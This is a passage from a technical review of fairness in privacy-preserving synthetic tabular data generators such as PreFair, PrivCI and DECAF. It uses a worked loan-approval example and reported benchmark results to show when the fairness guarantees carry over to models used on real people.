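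Van Breugel and colleagues add that the condition is also necessary if both distributions are faithful to their graphs. Their proof has a gap, because the predictor applies scores from one distribution to people from another. Suppose no column is explanatory, the release has no link between sex and the other columns, and its approval probability is 0.5 + 0.3A − 0.3X. Education and postcode both fail the test. In the real population, men have degrees and well-off postcodes more often than women, by the same margin, so a model trained on this release gives men and women the same distribution of scores. Each distribution is still faithful to its own graph. The two effects cancel only when the numbers match, so in practice a failed test is still a strong warning.

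### The PreFair trees on real applicants

The test gives different results for the two trees that PreFair can produce from the loan table. The greedy tree links approval only to education, so the Markov boundary of approval contains only education. Education is explanatory, so it passes automatically.

Exhaustive PreFair and PrivCI choose the higher-scoring tree, which links approval to both education and postcode. Postcode therefore has to be separated from sex given education in the real world. This condition fails because sex influences postcode directly.

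The following figures were calculated for the loan table, assuming no privacy noise and a model that has learned each training table exactly. They are not results from either paper. The scores are for applicants with a degree and a well-off postcode, a degree only, a well-off postcode only, and neither.

| Training table | Scores | Conditional gap in the training table | Parity gap, real applicants | Conditional gap, real applicants |
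|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Greedy PreFair | 0.656, 0.656, 0.344, 0.344 | 0 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Exhaustive PreFair and PrivCI | 0.784, 0.5, 0.5, 0.216 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| DECAF with X→Y cut | 0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| DECAF with S→X cut instead | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The greedy tree gives the same parity gap, 0.062, among real applicants as in its release, because the release keeps the real difference in education between men and women. The excess over 0.06 is again the part of postcode's influence that education has absorbed.

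Under the higher-scoring tree, a degree and a well-off postcode each add 0.284 to the score. In the release, 55% of male and female degree holders alike live in well-off areas, so postcode creates no gap between them. Among real degree holders, 60% of men and 40% of women live in such areas, so men score 0.671 on average and women 0.614. The same gap of 0.057 appears among people without a degree, and the education route adds another 0.057 to the parity gap. The repair removed about 5% of each original gap.

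Even that small improvement can disappear when the lender turns scores into decisions. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.4, a model trained on this release leads to the same decisions as one trained on the original records. Either way, the lender approves everyone who has a degree or a well-off postcode, including 60% of the men and 40% of the women who have no degree. With the greedy release and the same threshold, the lender approves all degree holders and nobody else, so the conditional gap stays at zero, but the parity gap grows to 0.2.

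A fair tree can also widen the conditional gap. The chain sex–education–postcode–approval meets PreFair's definition because education lies between sex and approval. A model trained on synthetic data from this chain uses only postcode, and gives the two postcodes scores of 0.656 and 0.344. The average scores of real men and women with the same education differ by 0.062, compared with 0.06 in the original records. Without noise, neither algorithm would choose this chain for the loan table, but it can be the best fair tree when education is closely associated with postcode and has little direct association with approval.

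Causal generators can have the same problem. Cutting S→X makes postcode independent of sex in the released data, but the approval network still uses postcode, and so does any model trained on its output. CFGAN's penalty may weaken either link, so a low penalty does not guarantee a fair model. DECAF's rule for conditional fairness, which follows from Proposition 1, avoids the problem by cutting X→Y.

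### What the publisher has to know

Greedy PreFair's statistical guarantee does not require a causal graph. Once the publisher has assigned each column a role, an optimal predictor uses only the admissible attributes, so people with equal admissible attributes get equal scores in any population. The deployed model is also justifiably fair in the causal sense, because an intervention that fixes the admissible attributes, such as education, also fixes the score, and changing a protected attribute such as sex cannot then alter it.

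The guarantee does not cover the parity gap, which depends on how admissible attributes are distributed. If 80% of men and 20% of women had degrees, the same greedy model would have a parity gap of 0.187.

Exhaustive PreFair and PrivCI also need only column roles as input, but their trees may link the outcome to inadmissible columns. A model trained on such a release is fair only if those columns are unrelated to sex among real people with the same admissible attributes. This is an assumption about the real world's causal graph, which neither algorithm takes as input. It could hold if, for example, sex affected postcode only through education. The arrow S→X in the loan table's actual graph violates it.

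The requirement concerns independence, not the direction of arrows. Van Breugel and colleagues similarly note that, for conditional fairness, their method needs only some of the graph's independence statements to be correct. A publisher who holds the original records could therefore test the requirement without a full causal graph, though the test would use some of the privacy budget. A user of the release can't test it, because sex and postcode appear independent given education in the released data. If the user checks a model on held-out synthetic rows, the model's conditional gap will be close to zero.

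The greedy rule reduces accuracy unnecessarily when an inadmissible column is harmless. If the table had a record of past repayments that was unrelated to sex, the other algorithms could link it directly to approval and produce a more accurate model with no conditional gap among real applicants. A publisher who knows enough about the real population to identify such columns can therefore preserve more useful information.

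### The promise about the release

PreFair and PrivCI do meet their formal guarantees. The proof by Pujol and colleagues covers a synthetic database whose distribution follows a fair tree, and Ghahramanpour and Milani constrain the distribution of the learned model. The higher-scoring loan release satisfies both conditions.

Ghahramanpour and Milani also warn that enforcing independence in the release does not guarantee that a later model will do better on every measure, because fairness measures capture different things. As the loan table shows, the gap can also return on the same measure when the population changes.

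A publisher can prevent this by withholding postcode from the higher-scoring release. The best predictor from the remaining columns uses only education and gives the same scores as the greedy tree, 0.656 and 0.344. A data-use agreement that forbids postcode as a model input would have the same effect if users complied. A version of Salimi and colleagues' theorem covers this case. It requires the outcome to be independent of the inadmissible columns the model uses, given the admissible columns it uses. But withholding columns makes the release less useful for other purposes.

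PrivCI's constraint can cover sets of columns, so the publisher could instead strengthen it by listing every inadmissible column alongside sex. Approval would then have to be independent of sex and postcode jointly given education, which is Capuchin's rule. PrivCI would exclude the link between postcode and approval and lose its advantage over the greedy algorithm on this table. In general, every fair tree that greedy PreFair excludes contains a link between an outcome and an inadmissible column. The extra association that PrivCI can preserve therefore depends on the same kind of link that can make a deployed model unfair.

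## What the methods achieved in tests

The loan-table figures assume that generators and models learn every pattern exactly. Real ones do not, so researchers train a model on a synthetic table and measure the fairness and accuracy of its predictions about real people. Most report accuracy as the AUC, also written AUROC. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random person who has the outcome a higher score than a random person who does not, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

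A fairness cut can lower the AUC even when the generator works perfectly. When tested on real applicants in the loan table, a model trained on the original records has an AUC of 0.731. DECAF's conditional cut or greedy PreFair lowers it to 0.656, because the model can no longer use postcode. DECAF's cuts for demographic parity lower it to 0.5, because synthetic approvals become random. A model that guesses at random also has no parity gap, so a small gap means little unless the AUC is well above 0.5.

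### DECAF's first results and a later test

In 2021, van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on the Adult census extract, with gender as the protected attribute and income as the outcome. They took the causal graph from Zhang and colleagues, trained a neural network on each synthetic table, and repeated the whole process ten times. They compared DECAF with an ordinary GAN and with FairGAN, an earlier fair generator that does not use a causal graph. The third column below shows how much the prediction changes when only a person's recorded gender changes.

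| Training data | AUC | Effect of switching gender | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| Ordinary GAN (WGAN-GP) | 0.798 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| DECAF without cuts | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

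The conditional cut removed about 80% of DECAF's parity gap and lowered the AUC by only 0.012. The demographic parity cut removed nearly all of the gap but lowered the AUC by 0.109. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that a user choosing on performance alone would pick one of the two most biased synthetic tables.

This test counts discriminatory decisions in the real records as correct, so removing discrimination looks like a loss of accuracy. In a second test, van Breugel and colleagues added discrimination to a credit dataset by changing some approvals to refusals for one ethnic group, then scored the models against the original decisions. The more approvals they changed, the worse the models trained on uncorrected synthetic data became. Cutting the arrows removed the added bias and gave more accurate models than FairGAN did.

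Other researchers got much less accurate models from DECAF. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) compared five generators on data about Portuguese school pupils, Open University students and American law students. Models trained on DECAF's tables had AUCs of 0.47, 0.51 and 0.71, while models trained on the real records had 0.97, 0.62 and 0.84. DECAF had the best fairness score of the five on the Open University and law student data, but its models for the Open University data were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues generated each table only once, and the school dataset has just 395 pupils. They also used default settings, so careful tuning might give better results.

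### PreFair against plain MST

Pujol and colleagues tested PreFair in 2023 on Adult, the COMPAS data about reoffending, and Census KDD, a larger census dataset with 299,285 rows. They generated ten synthetic datasets for each setting and tested the predictive models on the real records. The table shows greedy PreFair's results at ε = 1 as percentages of plain MST's, with a neural network as the predictive model. For every measure except accuracy, a figure below 100% is an improvement.

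| Measure | Adult | COMPAS | Census KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in one-way marginals | 100.5% | 96.5% | 101.4% |
| Error in two-way marginals | 106.0% | 119.8% | 100.8% |
| Error in the strength of associations | 131.6% | 103.3% | 104.3% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 86.2% | 99.6% |
| Parity gap | 64.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Conditional gap | 64.8% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| Running time | 92.9% | 97.8% | 92.8% |

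PreFair removed about a third of MST's parity gap on all three datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy on the two census datasets. Pujol and colleagues write that the extra error in marginals on those two datasets was at most 2%, but their table shows 6% for pairs of columns in Adult. The error in the strength of associations also rose by almost a third on Adult, so PreFair's constraint distorts the data more than their text suggests.

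Accuracy fell most on COMPAS, to 86% of MST's. Pujol and colleagues attribute this to the larger inequities in that dataset, since removing a stronger link changes the distribution more. The choice of admissible columns probably contributed too. They declared six columns admissible on Adult but only two on COMPAS, the number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, so the generator could link reoffending directly only to those two.

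In theory, an optimal model trained on unlimited data from greedy PreFair would have a conditional gap of zero. The remaining gaps, which were 22.5% to 65% as large as MST's, come from finite tables and imperfect models. The measure can also understate discrimination because it averages signed differences between groups, so an advantage for men at one level of education can cancel an advantage for women at another.

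Results also depended on the predictive model. On COMPAS, the conditional measures fell to an average of 20% of their values with MST, and the other measures to 45%, across three types of model and three privacy budgets. The reductions were largest for linear regression, where the measures fell to 14% and 35%.

The exhaustive version performed worse than the greedy one, although it was supposed to find better trees. On Adult, its error in two-way marginals was 7% above MST's at ε = 0.1 and as much as 60% above at ε = 10. At ε = 10, models trained on its data were also about 4% less accurate. It took up to ten times as long as MST, averaging 1,344 seconds at ε = 0.1, and Pujol and colleagues could not run it on Census KDD.

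They attribute the errors to the noise from measuring every pair of columns. This explanation is doubtful at the largest budget, ε = 10. If those measurements use a third of the budget and δ is 10⁻⁶, the formula in their proof gives noise of only about 10 people per score, in a table of almost 49,000. With so little noise, the search should come close to the best fair tree.

### PrivCI's gains and their possible source

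PrivCI also allows more trees than greedy PreFair, but it does not use the exhaustive search. In March 2026, Ghahramanpour and Milani compared PrivCI with greedy PreFair on five datasets, using logistic regression as the predictive model. The table gives PrivCI's average result minus PreFair's, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Dataset | AUC | Distance from the real data | Conditional dependence | Equalised-odds gap |
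|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.000 | −0.0007 | 0.0000 | +0.003 |
| COMPAS | +0.089* | −0.0108* | 0.0000 | +0.013 |
| Dutch census | +0.041* | −0.0009* | 0.0000 | −0.022* |
| German credit | +0.050* | −0.0027 | +0.0007 | −0.013 |
| Law school | +0.102* | −0.0039* | +0.0002 | −0.053* |

Distance means total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On a second measure of fidelity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, PrivCI was significantly better on every dataset except Adult, where the two algorithms choose similar trees and there is little room for improvement.

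Conditional dependence is the mutual information between the protected attribute and the outcome among people with equal admissible attributes. Both algorithms brought it far below MST's level, and Ghahramanpour and Milani found no significant difference between them. Their tests were one-sided and could only detect whether PrivCI was better, so the results do not establish that it is no worse.

Equalised odds requires a model to give both groups positive predictions at equal rates among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. PrivCI came significantly closer to this only on the Dutch and law-school data.

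A likely source of the gains in AUC is the kind of link that can bring discrimination back. For COMPAS, Ghahramanpour and Milani declared only age admissible. Greedy PreFair therefore cannot link reoffending directly to the number of prior offences, while PrivCI can, as long as no forbidden path connects that number to race. The gain is similar for the loan table, where PrivCI's release gives an AUC of 0.731 and the greedy release 0.656, but PrivCI's release leaves a conditional gap of 0.057 among real applicants.

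It isn't known whether the same happens on the five datasets. Ghahramanpour and Milani measured conditional dependence in the synthetic tables, where PrivCI enforces independence by design, but didn't report the conditional gap in predictions about real people. The higher AUCs are good evidence of usefulness, but without that measurement we can't tell whether the extra accuracy comes with extra discrimination.

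### Nine generators compared

In September 2026, Golob and colleagues published the broadest test so far. They applied the cuts for unawareness, conditional fairness and demographic parity to three marginal-based generators, four causal GANs and two causal diffusion generators. Six of these nine generators are private and ran at three privacy budgets each. The other three ran without a privacy budget, which makes 21 configurations. Each configuration ran on two datasets, with three assignments of column roles per dataset, with each of the three cuts and with no cut, and with five random seeds, for a total of 2,520 runs.

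They held out 30% of the real records, trained a random forest on each synthetic table, and measured the parity gap in its predictions for the held-out people. This gap can show that a release meets a formal fairness condition but still leads to unfair predictions about real people. If a role assignment had several protected attributes, they used the largest gap. They also compared each run with an otherwise identical run without a cut, because random variation between runs was about as large as the effects of the cuts.

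The table gives the averages for each family, with the private generators at ε = 10:

| Family and cut | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-based, no cut | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| Marginal-based, unawareness | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.192 | 0.666 |
| Marginal-based, conditional fairness | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
| Marginal-based, demographic parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
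| Causal GAN, no cut | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| Causal GAN, unawareness | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
| Causal GAN, conditional fairness | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| Causal GAN, demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion, no cut | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| Causal diffusion, unawareness | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
| Causal diffusion, conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
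| Causal diffusion, demographic parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

On Adult, the conditional cut removed 41% of the gap in the marginal-based family, 78% in the causal GANs and 76% in the diffusion generators, while AUC fell by 0.057, 0.158 and 0.183 respectively. The marginal-based cuts lost less AUC for each point of gap removed, but they could not remove as much of the gap. Even their demographic-parity cut left a gap of 0.103 at an AUC of 0.640. The causal generators' conditional cut left a gap of less than 0.04 at an only slightly lower AUC, which is the study's best evidence for cutting causal arrows.

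Golob and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of links. To reach demographic parity on Adult, the causal generators needed 8.75 cuts on average, while the marginal-based graphs needed 4.24 to break the forbidden paths. Each cut removed about the same amount of disparity in both, but cuts in the causal graphs lowered AUC about 2.5 times as much.

Another possible reason appears in the loan table, where the marginal-based release that leaves sex unconnected gives an AUC of 0.731 and a gap of 0.114 for real applicants, while DECAF's random approvals give an AUC of 0.5 and no gap. On Adult, the marginal-based methods are also more accurate and leave more disparity.

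The COMPAS results are weaker. The gap after a cut never fell below 0.137, and the confidence intervals for the reductions extend 0.03 to 0.05 in each direction. In the diffusion family, unawareness should remove less of the disparity than conditional fairness, but it left a slightly smaller gap and a higher AUC. Golob and colleagues state that the expected order, with demographic parity removing the most disparity and unawareness the least, holds in five of the six combinations of family and dataset. In their table it holds in only four, because both causal families depart from it on COMPAS.

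#### Whether diffusion is the fairest

Golob and colleagues emphasize above all that diffusion gives the fairest release. Averaged over the two datasets, the gap after the conditional cut is 0.099 for diffusion, 0.128 for the causal GANs and 0.152 for the marginal-based generators. After the demographic-parity cut, it is 0.081, 0.089 and 0.136, respectively. On Adult alone, however, the causal GANs leave slightly smaller gaps than diffusion under both cuts.

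The demographic-parity result is weak evidence for diffusion. The models rank people no better than chance on Adult (AUC 0.493) and barely better on COMPAS (AUC 0.515). On COMPAS, the groups' positive prediction rates still differ by 0.137.

To exclude models that look fair only because they have learned nothing, Golob and colleagues kept only runs in which the release without a cut gave an AUC above 0.6. But this filter does not test the release after the cut, where the AUC collapses. The loan table shows that a correct cut can make the outcome random. If that happened here, the cut rather than diffusion explains both the collapse and the small gap.

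The conditional cut provides better support because the diffusion models keep AUCs of 0.622 and 0.601, but on Adult they still lose 60% of their advantage over guessing. The parity gap also measures this cut imperfectly, since even a perfect conditional cut leaves a gap of 0.06 on the loan table. A generator with a smaller gap may also have damaged the influence of education. Golob and colleagues say their findings also hold for the conditional gap but do not give the figures.

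The marginal-based generators had the best fidelity. The average distance between real and synthetic two-way marginals on Adult was 0.047 for MST, 0.103 for the diffusion generator without privacy and 0.597 for the original DECAF. Across all nine generators, the conditional cut changed this distance by only 0.001 and the demographic-parity cut by 0.004. The cuts could still be harmful. In a table with 14 columns, only 13 of the 91 pairs include the outcome, so the average can stay almost the same while the outcome becomes unpredictable.

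#### The effect of the privacy budget

Stronger privacy hardly changed the effect of the cuts. At ε = 1, 10 and 1,000, the average gap across the six private generators was between 0.09 and 0.13 after the conditional cut and between 0.08 and 0.12 after the demographic-parity cut. This is plausible, since noise does not restore a link that a cut has removed.

Van Breugel and colleagues suggested making DECAF private by adding noise to the training of its discriminator. When Golob and colleagues tried this, 168 of 360 runs produced a synthetic table with only one outcome, such as a low income for everyone. The same failure occurred once in 360 runs with a different GAN design and never with private diffusion. Diffusion is therefore a more reliable basis for private causal generation, regardless of how it ranks on fairness.

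#### One graph for each dataset

Golob and colleagues drew the causal graphs for Adult and COMPAS by hand from domain knowledge and kept them fixed in all runs of the GAN and diffusion generators. The marginal-based generators selected their own links. The 2,520 runs therefore show how the choice of generator affects the results, but not how the choice of causal graph does.

A comparison with the 2021 test suggests that the choice of graph may strongly affect the results. On Adult, van Breugel and colleagues reduced the parity gap from 0.198 to 0.054 with the unawareness cut, which targets mainly the direct arrow from gender to income. In the 2026 study, the same type of cut left the diffusion generators' gap at 0.159 and reduced the causal GANs' gap only from 0.164 to 0.144. The two studies also used different columns, role assignments and predictive models, so the graph may not be the only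 reason. But the graph determines how much of a disparity the generator can attribute to the direct arrow.

### Cutting in the generator or correcting later

A publisher could also release an ordinary synthetic table and leave whoever trains a model on it to correct for discrimination. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight methods for doing this in 2026, mainly on tables from the private generator AIM. They used four datasets, three types of predictive model, twelve privacy budgets between 0.05 and 20, and 20 random seeds.

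Three of the corrections change the data before training. Reweighing, for instance, weights rows differently to weaken the link between the protected attribute and the outcome. Two others add a fairness constraint to the training. The last three change a finished model's predictions. One of these, reject option classification, reverses uncertain predictions near the decision threshold if this makes the outcome fairer. Another, equalised-odds post-processing, randomly changes some predictions, with probabilities that bring the groups' error rates together.

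On average, the corrections reduced the parity gap by 0.088 and the difference between groups in true positive rates by 0.119, but increased the difference in overall accuracy by 0.020. Corrections after training gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy, and beat those before training in 73% of comparisons and those during training in 79%. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that corrections after training do better because they work on the model's decisions and do not have to learn a correction from noisy data.

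The later corrections normally need real records for calibration, and the generator's privacy guarantee does not cover the people in those records. Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore repeated the test with private synthetic records for calibration and reached the same conclusion. They also found that MST limits what any correction can achieve. Models trained on its tables were much less accurate than corrected models trained on real data, even at large privacy budgets. PreFair and PrivCI build on MST and probably have the same limit.

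Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not test cuts inside a generator, so Golob and colleagues added three versions of MST to the same benchmark. These are some of the parity gaps on real test data at ε = 10:

| Intervention on MST's synthetic data | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reweighing, before training | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Exponentiated gradient, during training | 0.058 | 0.053 |
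| Reject option, after training | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Equalised odds, after training | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Conditional cut in the generator | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Demographic-parity cut in the generator | 0.006 | 0.148 |

On Adult, the demographic-parity cut did slightly better than the best later correction. On COMPAS, equalised-odds post-processing did far better than any of the three cuts, and reweighing also beat them all. At ε = 1, the conditional cut did not reduce the gap on COMPAS, which was 0.111 compared with 0.109 without any intervention.

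None of these models predicted well. Golob and colleagues report that every method scored within about one percentage point of a model that always predicts the more common outcome. That constant model is right for 76% of people in Adult and 53% in COMPAS, and its parity gap is zero. The comparison therefore shows which interventions narrow the gap, but not whether the resulting models are useful.

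Golob and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer a cut in the generator even when a later correction works better. A publisher cannot make unknown users apply a correction, but the table they receive already reflects the cut. However, a cut that removes only a fifth of the gap, as on COMPAS, gives those users little protection.

A publisher could also combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues applied four corrections before training and found that fairness scores generally improved more on synthetic data than on real data. On the law-school data, for example, reweighing raised the score by 21.5% for tables from a generator called CTGAN and by 5.7% for the real records. But the CTGAN score started lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.87 for the real records, and the larger improvement only closed that gap. Both scores were about 0.91 to 0.92 after reweighing. DECAF's score was already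 0.91, and reweighing raised it by only 1.7%.

### Disparities that synthesis adds

The cuts and corrections deal with disparities in predictions, but a generator can also reproduce one group's data less accurately than another's. Andrey and colleagues measured this on almost 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten white people for every Black person. They compared the two-way marginals of the real and synthetic data separately for each group. The table gives the average distances between them, multiplied by 100.

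| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.85 | 7.19 | 16.32 | 16.59 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 7.57 | 6.96 | 16.05 | 16.34 |
| MST without privacy noise | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |
| Separate MST for each group, ε = 10 | 4.84 | 5.10 | 7.80 | 7.13 |

Every generator tested was less faithful to Black people's data. Removing the privacy noise from MST barely changes the figures, so noise explains almost none of the difference. MST's dependency tree is too simple to capture the relevant patterns, and a larger privacy budget cannot fix that. PreFair and PrivCI use the same kind of tree and restrict it further.

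Andrey and colleagues separated the causes by using artificial data, where they could shrink one group or make its patterns more complex. Each change could make that group's synthetic data less accurate, and the two effects added up. With AIM and PrivBayes, privacy noise further disadvantaged the smaller group, because the same amount of noise is a larger share of a smaller count. On the loan table at ε = 1, for example, MST's noise is about 16 people per two-way count, which is 3% of a group of 500 but 32% of a group of 50.

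Earlier studies reviewed by Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that private training can reduce accuracy most for minorities. With synthetic data, some generators amplified the imbalance between groups and others reduced it. Marginal-based generators usually treated groups more evenly than GANs did.

These findings are consistent with the stable gaps reported by Golob and colleagues, because a parity gap can stay the same while the data about one group become less accurate. Different measures can also give different results within one study. MST's data were least faithful for Black people, but models trained on them lost more accuracy for women than for men. At ε = 10, the AUC fell by about 0.10 for white and Black women and by about 0.08 for white and Black men.

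One remedy is to train a separate generator for each group. For MST at ε = 10, this halved the error in Black people's marginals. Most of the benefit disappeared at ε = 1, because each generator had fewer records and the noise was therefore relatively larger. Better marginals also did not always improve predictions. At ε = 10, training separate generators increased the loss of AUC for Black men from 0.08 to 0.16.

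This remedy also works against PreFair's purpose. A separate generator for each sex would learn men's and women's approval rates directly, including the part of the difference that arises through postcode. A publisher who wanted both equal fidelity and justifiable fairness would have to use the same outcome model, based only on admissible attributes, for every group.

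## What each error in the assumptions does to the guarantee

Capuchin, PreFair and the causal generators rely on different assumptions, so a mistake that invalidates one guarantee can leave another valid. We can trace these effects in the loan table because we know its true graph: S→A, S→X, A→Y and X→Y. Unless stated otherwise, education is admissible, postcode is not, and the publisher wants to remove the conditional gap of 0.06. We calculated the figures for the loan table assuming perfect learning and no privacy noise.

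### A missing arrow

If the publisher overlooks that men and women live in different areas and omits S→X from the graph, the only remaining path between sex and postcode runs through approval. Approval is a collider on that path, so postcode looks harmless. The method of Zhang, Wu and Wu finds no forbidden path, so it measures an effect of zero. CFGAN never passes sex to the postcode network, so it has no effect to penalise. DECAF finds postcode d-separated from sex and keeps X→Y.

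The result is the same as when a publisher cuts S→X instead of X→Y. A model trained on the release reproduces the full gap of 0.06 among real applicants, but the release itself has no conditional gap, so checking only the release will not reveal the error.

The publisher can find this error in the original records. The graph implies that sex and postcode are independent, but 300 of the 500 men and only 200 of the 500 women live in well-off areas. If the two columns were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion tables. Privacy noise makes the difference harder to detect. At ε = 1, MST adds noise of about 16 people to each count, which would leave the difference visible, but at ε = 0.1 the noise would be about 160 people and could hide it.

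The test can miss a weak arrow even without noise. In a table of this size, chance alone often produces a difference of 0.06 between the shares of men and women in well-off areas. A real difference of that size in one column would add only about 0.02 to the conditional gap, but a table with many weak proxies could have a large total gap.

Other missing arrows do less damage. If the publisher leaves out X→Y, the approval network receives only education. It gives scores of 0.656 and 0.344, as the greedy PreFair tree does, and the conditional gap is zero.

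Leaving out a direct arrow from sex to approval is also fairly harmless. Suppose the lender favours men, with an approval probability of 0.15 + 0.1S + 0.3A + 0.3X. A network without sex as an input cannot reproduce this preference directly, but part of it is attributed to education and postcode, because men have higher values of both on average. This raises the apparent effect of each from 0.3 to 0.319. After the publisher cuts X→Y, the conditional gap is zero and the parity gap is 0.064 instead of 0.06. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the same thing happens when a publisher deletes the protected column, because hiding race strengthens the apparent link between postcode and loans.

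Capuchin and greedy PreFair use no arrows, so this mistake cannot occur in them. Exhaustive PreFair and PrivCI use no arrows either, but their link between postcode and approval affects a deployed model in nearly the same way as overlooking S→X.

### An extra arrow

Now suppose that half of the men and half of the women live in well-off areas, but the publisher draws S→X anyway. The original data have no conditional gap given education, so postcode is a harmless predictor. DECAF still cuts X→Y, which lowers the AUC of a later model from 0.725 to 0.65 without making it fairer.

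An extra arrow in the assumed graph can open new paths between columns but cannot block existing ones. A rule based on d-separation therefore still makes every cut it would have made on the correct graph, and possibly more. An extra arrow also does little harm to training, because the convergence proof for *DECAF* requires the data to satisfy the independencies that the graph implies, and a graph with more arrows implies fewer.

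Some extra arrows are harmless. If the publisher draws S→Y although the lender never reacts to sex, a well-trained approval network learns not to depend on that input, so replacing it with a surrogate changes nothing.

Methods that tolerate small effects can lose more. With the correct graph and a threshold of 0.05, Zhang and colleagues' method removes only a small part of postcode's influence. If the graph included a false arrow A→X, education would be on both a permitted and a forbidden route, which would make it a recanting witness, and the method would delete X→Y entirely.

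For a publisher who is unsure about an arrow, drawing it risks accuracy, and leaving it out risks the guarantee.

### A reversed arrow

If the publisher draws X→S instead of S→X, no independence test can reveal the mistake. The two graphs connect the same pairs of columns and have the same collider, A→Y←X, so they imply the same independencies. A generator that produces postcode before sex can still reproduce the loan table exactly. Van Breugel and colleagues note that any graph implying the same independencies is good enough for training, although the functions are often easier to learn in the true causal direction.

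The effect on fairness depends on how the publisher defines a forbidden route. Under DECAF's d-separation rules, the direction of the edge between postcode and sex doesn't matter. The two are neighbours in either graph, so conditioning on education cannot separate them, and the rule for conditional fairness still cuts X→Y.

A definition based on directed paths fails because the only directed path from sex to approval in the reversed graph runs through education, which is admissible. The publisher therefore declares the table fair and cuts nothing, and the conditional gap stays at 0.06. The graph also leads to wrong predictions about interventions, because sex no longer affects postcode in it. The predicted approval rates are 0.53 for do(S = 1) and 0.47 for do(S = 0), a difference of 0.06, which is half the true difference of 0.12.

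A wrongly directed arrow affects CFGAN and Zhang and colleagues' method, as well as some of the generators that Golob and colleagues tested. Their definition of fairness is the same for all three families of generator, but it depends on arrow direction only in the GAN and diffusion families, because marginal-based generators have no arrows.

The data can reveal some reversed arrows. Drawing Y→A instead of A→Y would imply that sex and approval are independent among people with the same kind of postcode. The loan table contradicts this, since men's approval rate is 0.06 higher than women's within each kind of postcode.

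Background knowledge can prevent the worst reversals. No column in a loan application causes an applicant's sex, so the publisher can rule out every arrow into S. Van Breugel and colleagues did something similar for their credit data by specifying in the graph-finding algorithm that nothing causes age or ethnicity. Ruling out arrows is harder for attributes that can change, such as religion or citizenship. For example, a neighbourhood could plausibly influence a resident's religion, as well as the reverse.

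### DECAF's tests with altered graphs

Van Breugel and colleagues tested these three kinds of error on credit data with 15 columns. They started from a graph of 40 arrows that an algorithm had estimated from the data. As in their main credit experiment, they added discrimination by refusing credit to members of one ethnic group, here with probability 0.8. They then removed, added or reversed arrows at random and ran each test ten times.

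For comparison, their results with the unaltered graph are below. The AUC measures predictions of the original, undistorted decisions for the disadvantaged group.

| Version of DECAF | AUC | Effect of switching ethnicity | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0.713 | 0.432 | 0.511 |
| Unawareness | 0.877 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Demographic parity | 0.875 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

Van Breugel and colleagues present the results for the altered graphs only as plots. As they removed more arrows, the synthetic data became less realistic and the AUC fell. Both stayed stable when they added or reversed arrows. This fits the theory, because removing an arrow forces the generator to satisfy a false independence, while adding one does not.

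They also write that DECAF can "still debias" under all three kinds of error, naming the unawareness version and the version without cuts. They probably meant the demographic-parity version rather than the one without cuts.

This is weak evidence that the fairness guarantee survives a wrong graph. The added discrimination acts through the direct arrow from ethnicity to approval. The unawareness cut removes that arrow whatever the rest of the graph looks like, and if a random deletion removes it first, the generator still cannot use it. Van Breugel and colleagues also allowed no new arrows between ethnicity and any ancestor of approval, to keep indirect discrimination constant.

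The dangerous error is a missing arrow from the protected attribute to a proxy. With 40 arrows in the graph, deleting one at random would remove a particular arrow in only one run out of 40 on average. The average result over ten runs could easily look stable even if deleting that arrow would bring back an entire forbidden route.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose the lender ignores postcode but reacts to parental wealth (U), which is not in the table. Half of the men and half of the women have wealthy parents. A person has a degree with probability 0.2 + 0.2S + 0.4U and is approved with probability 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.3U. As before, 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees.

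Sex influences approval only through education, so the lender is justifiably fair. Setting everyone's education to a degree would give men and women the same approval rate, 0.65. The recorded rates nevertheless differ among people with equal education:

| Applicants | Men, recorded | Women, recorded | Both, after enforcing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.71 |
| No degree | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

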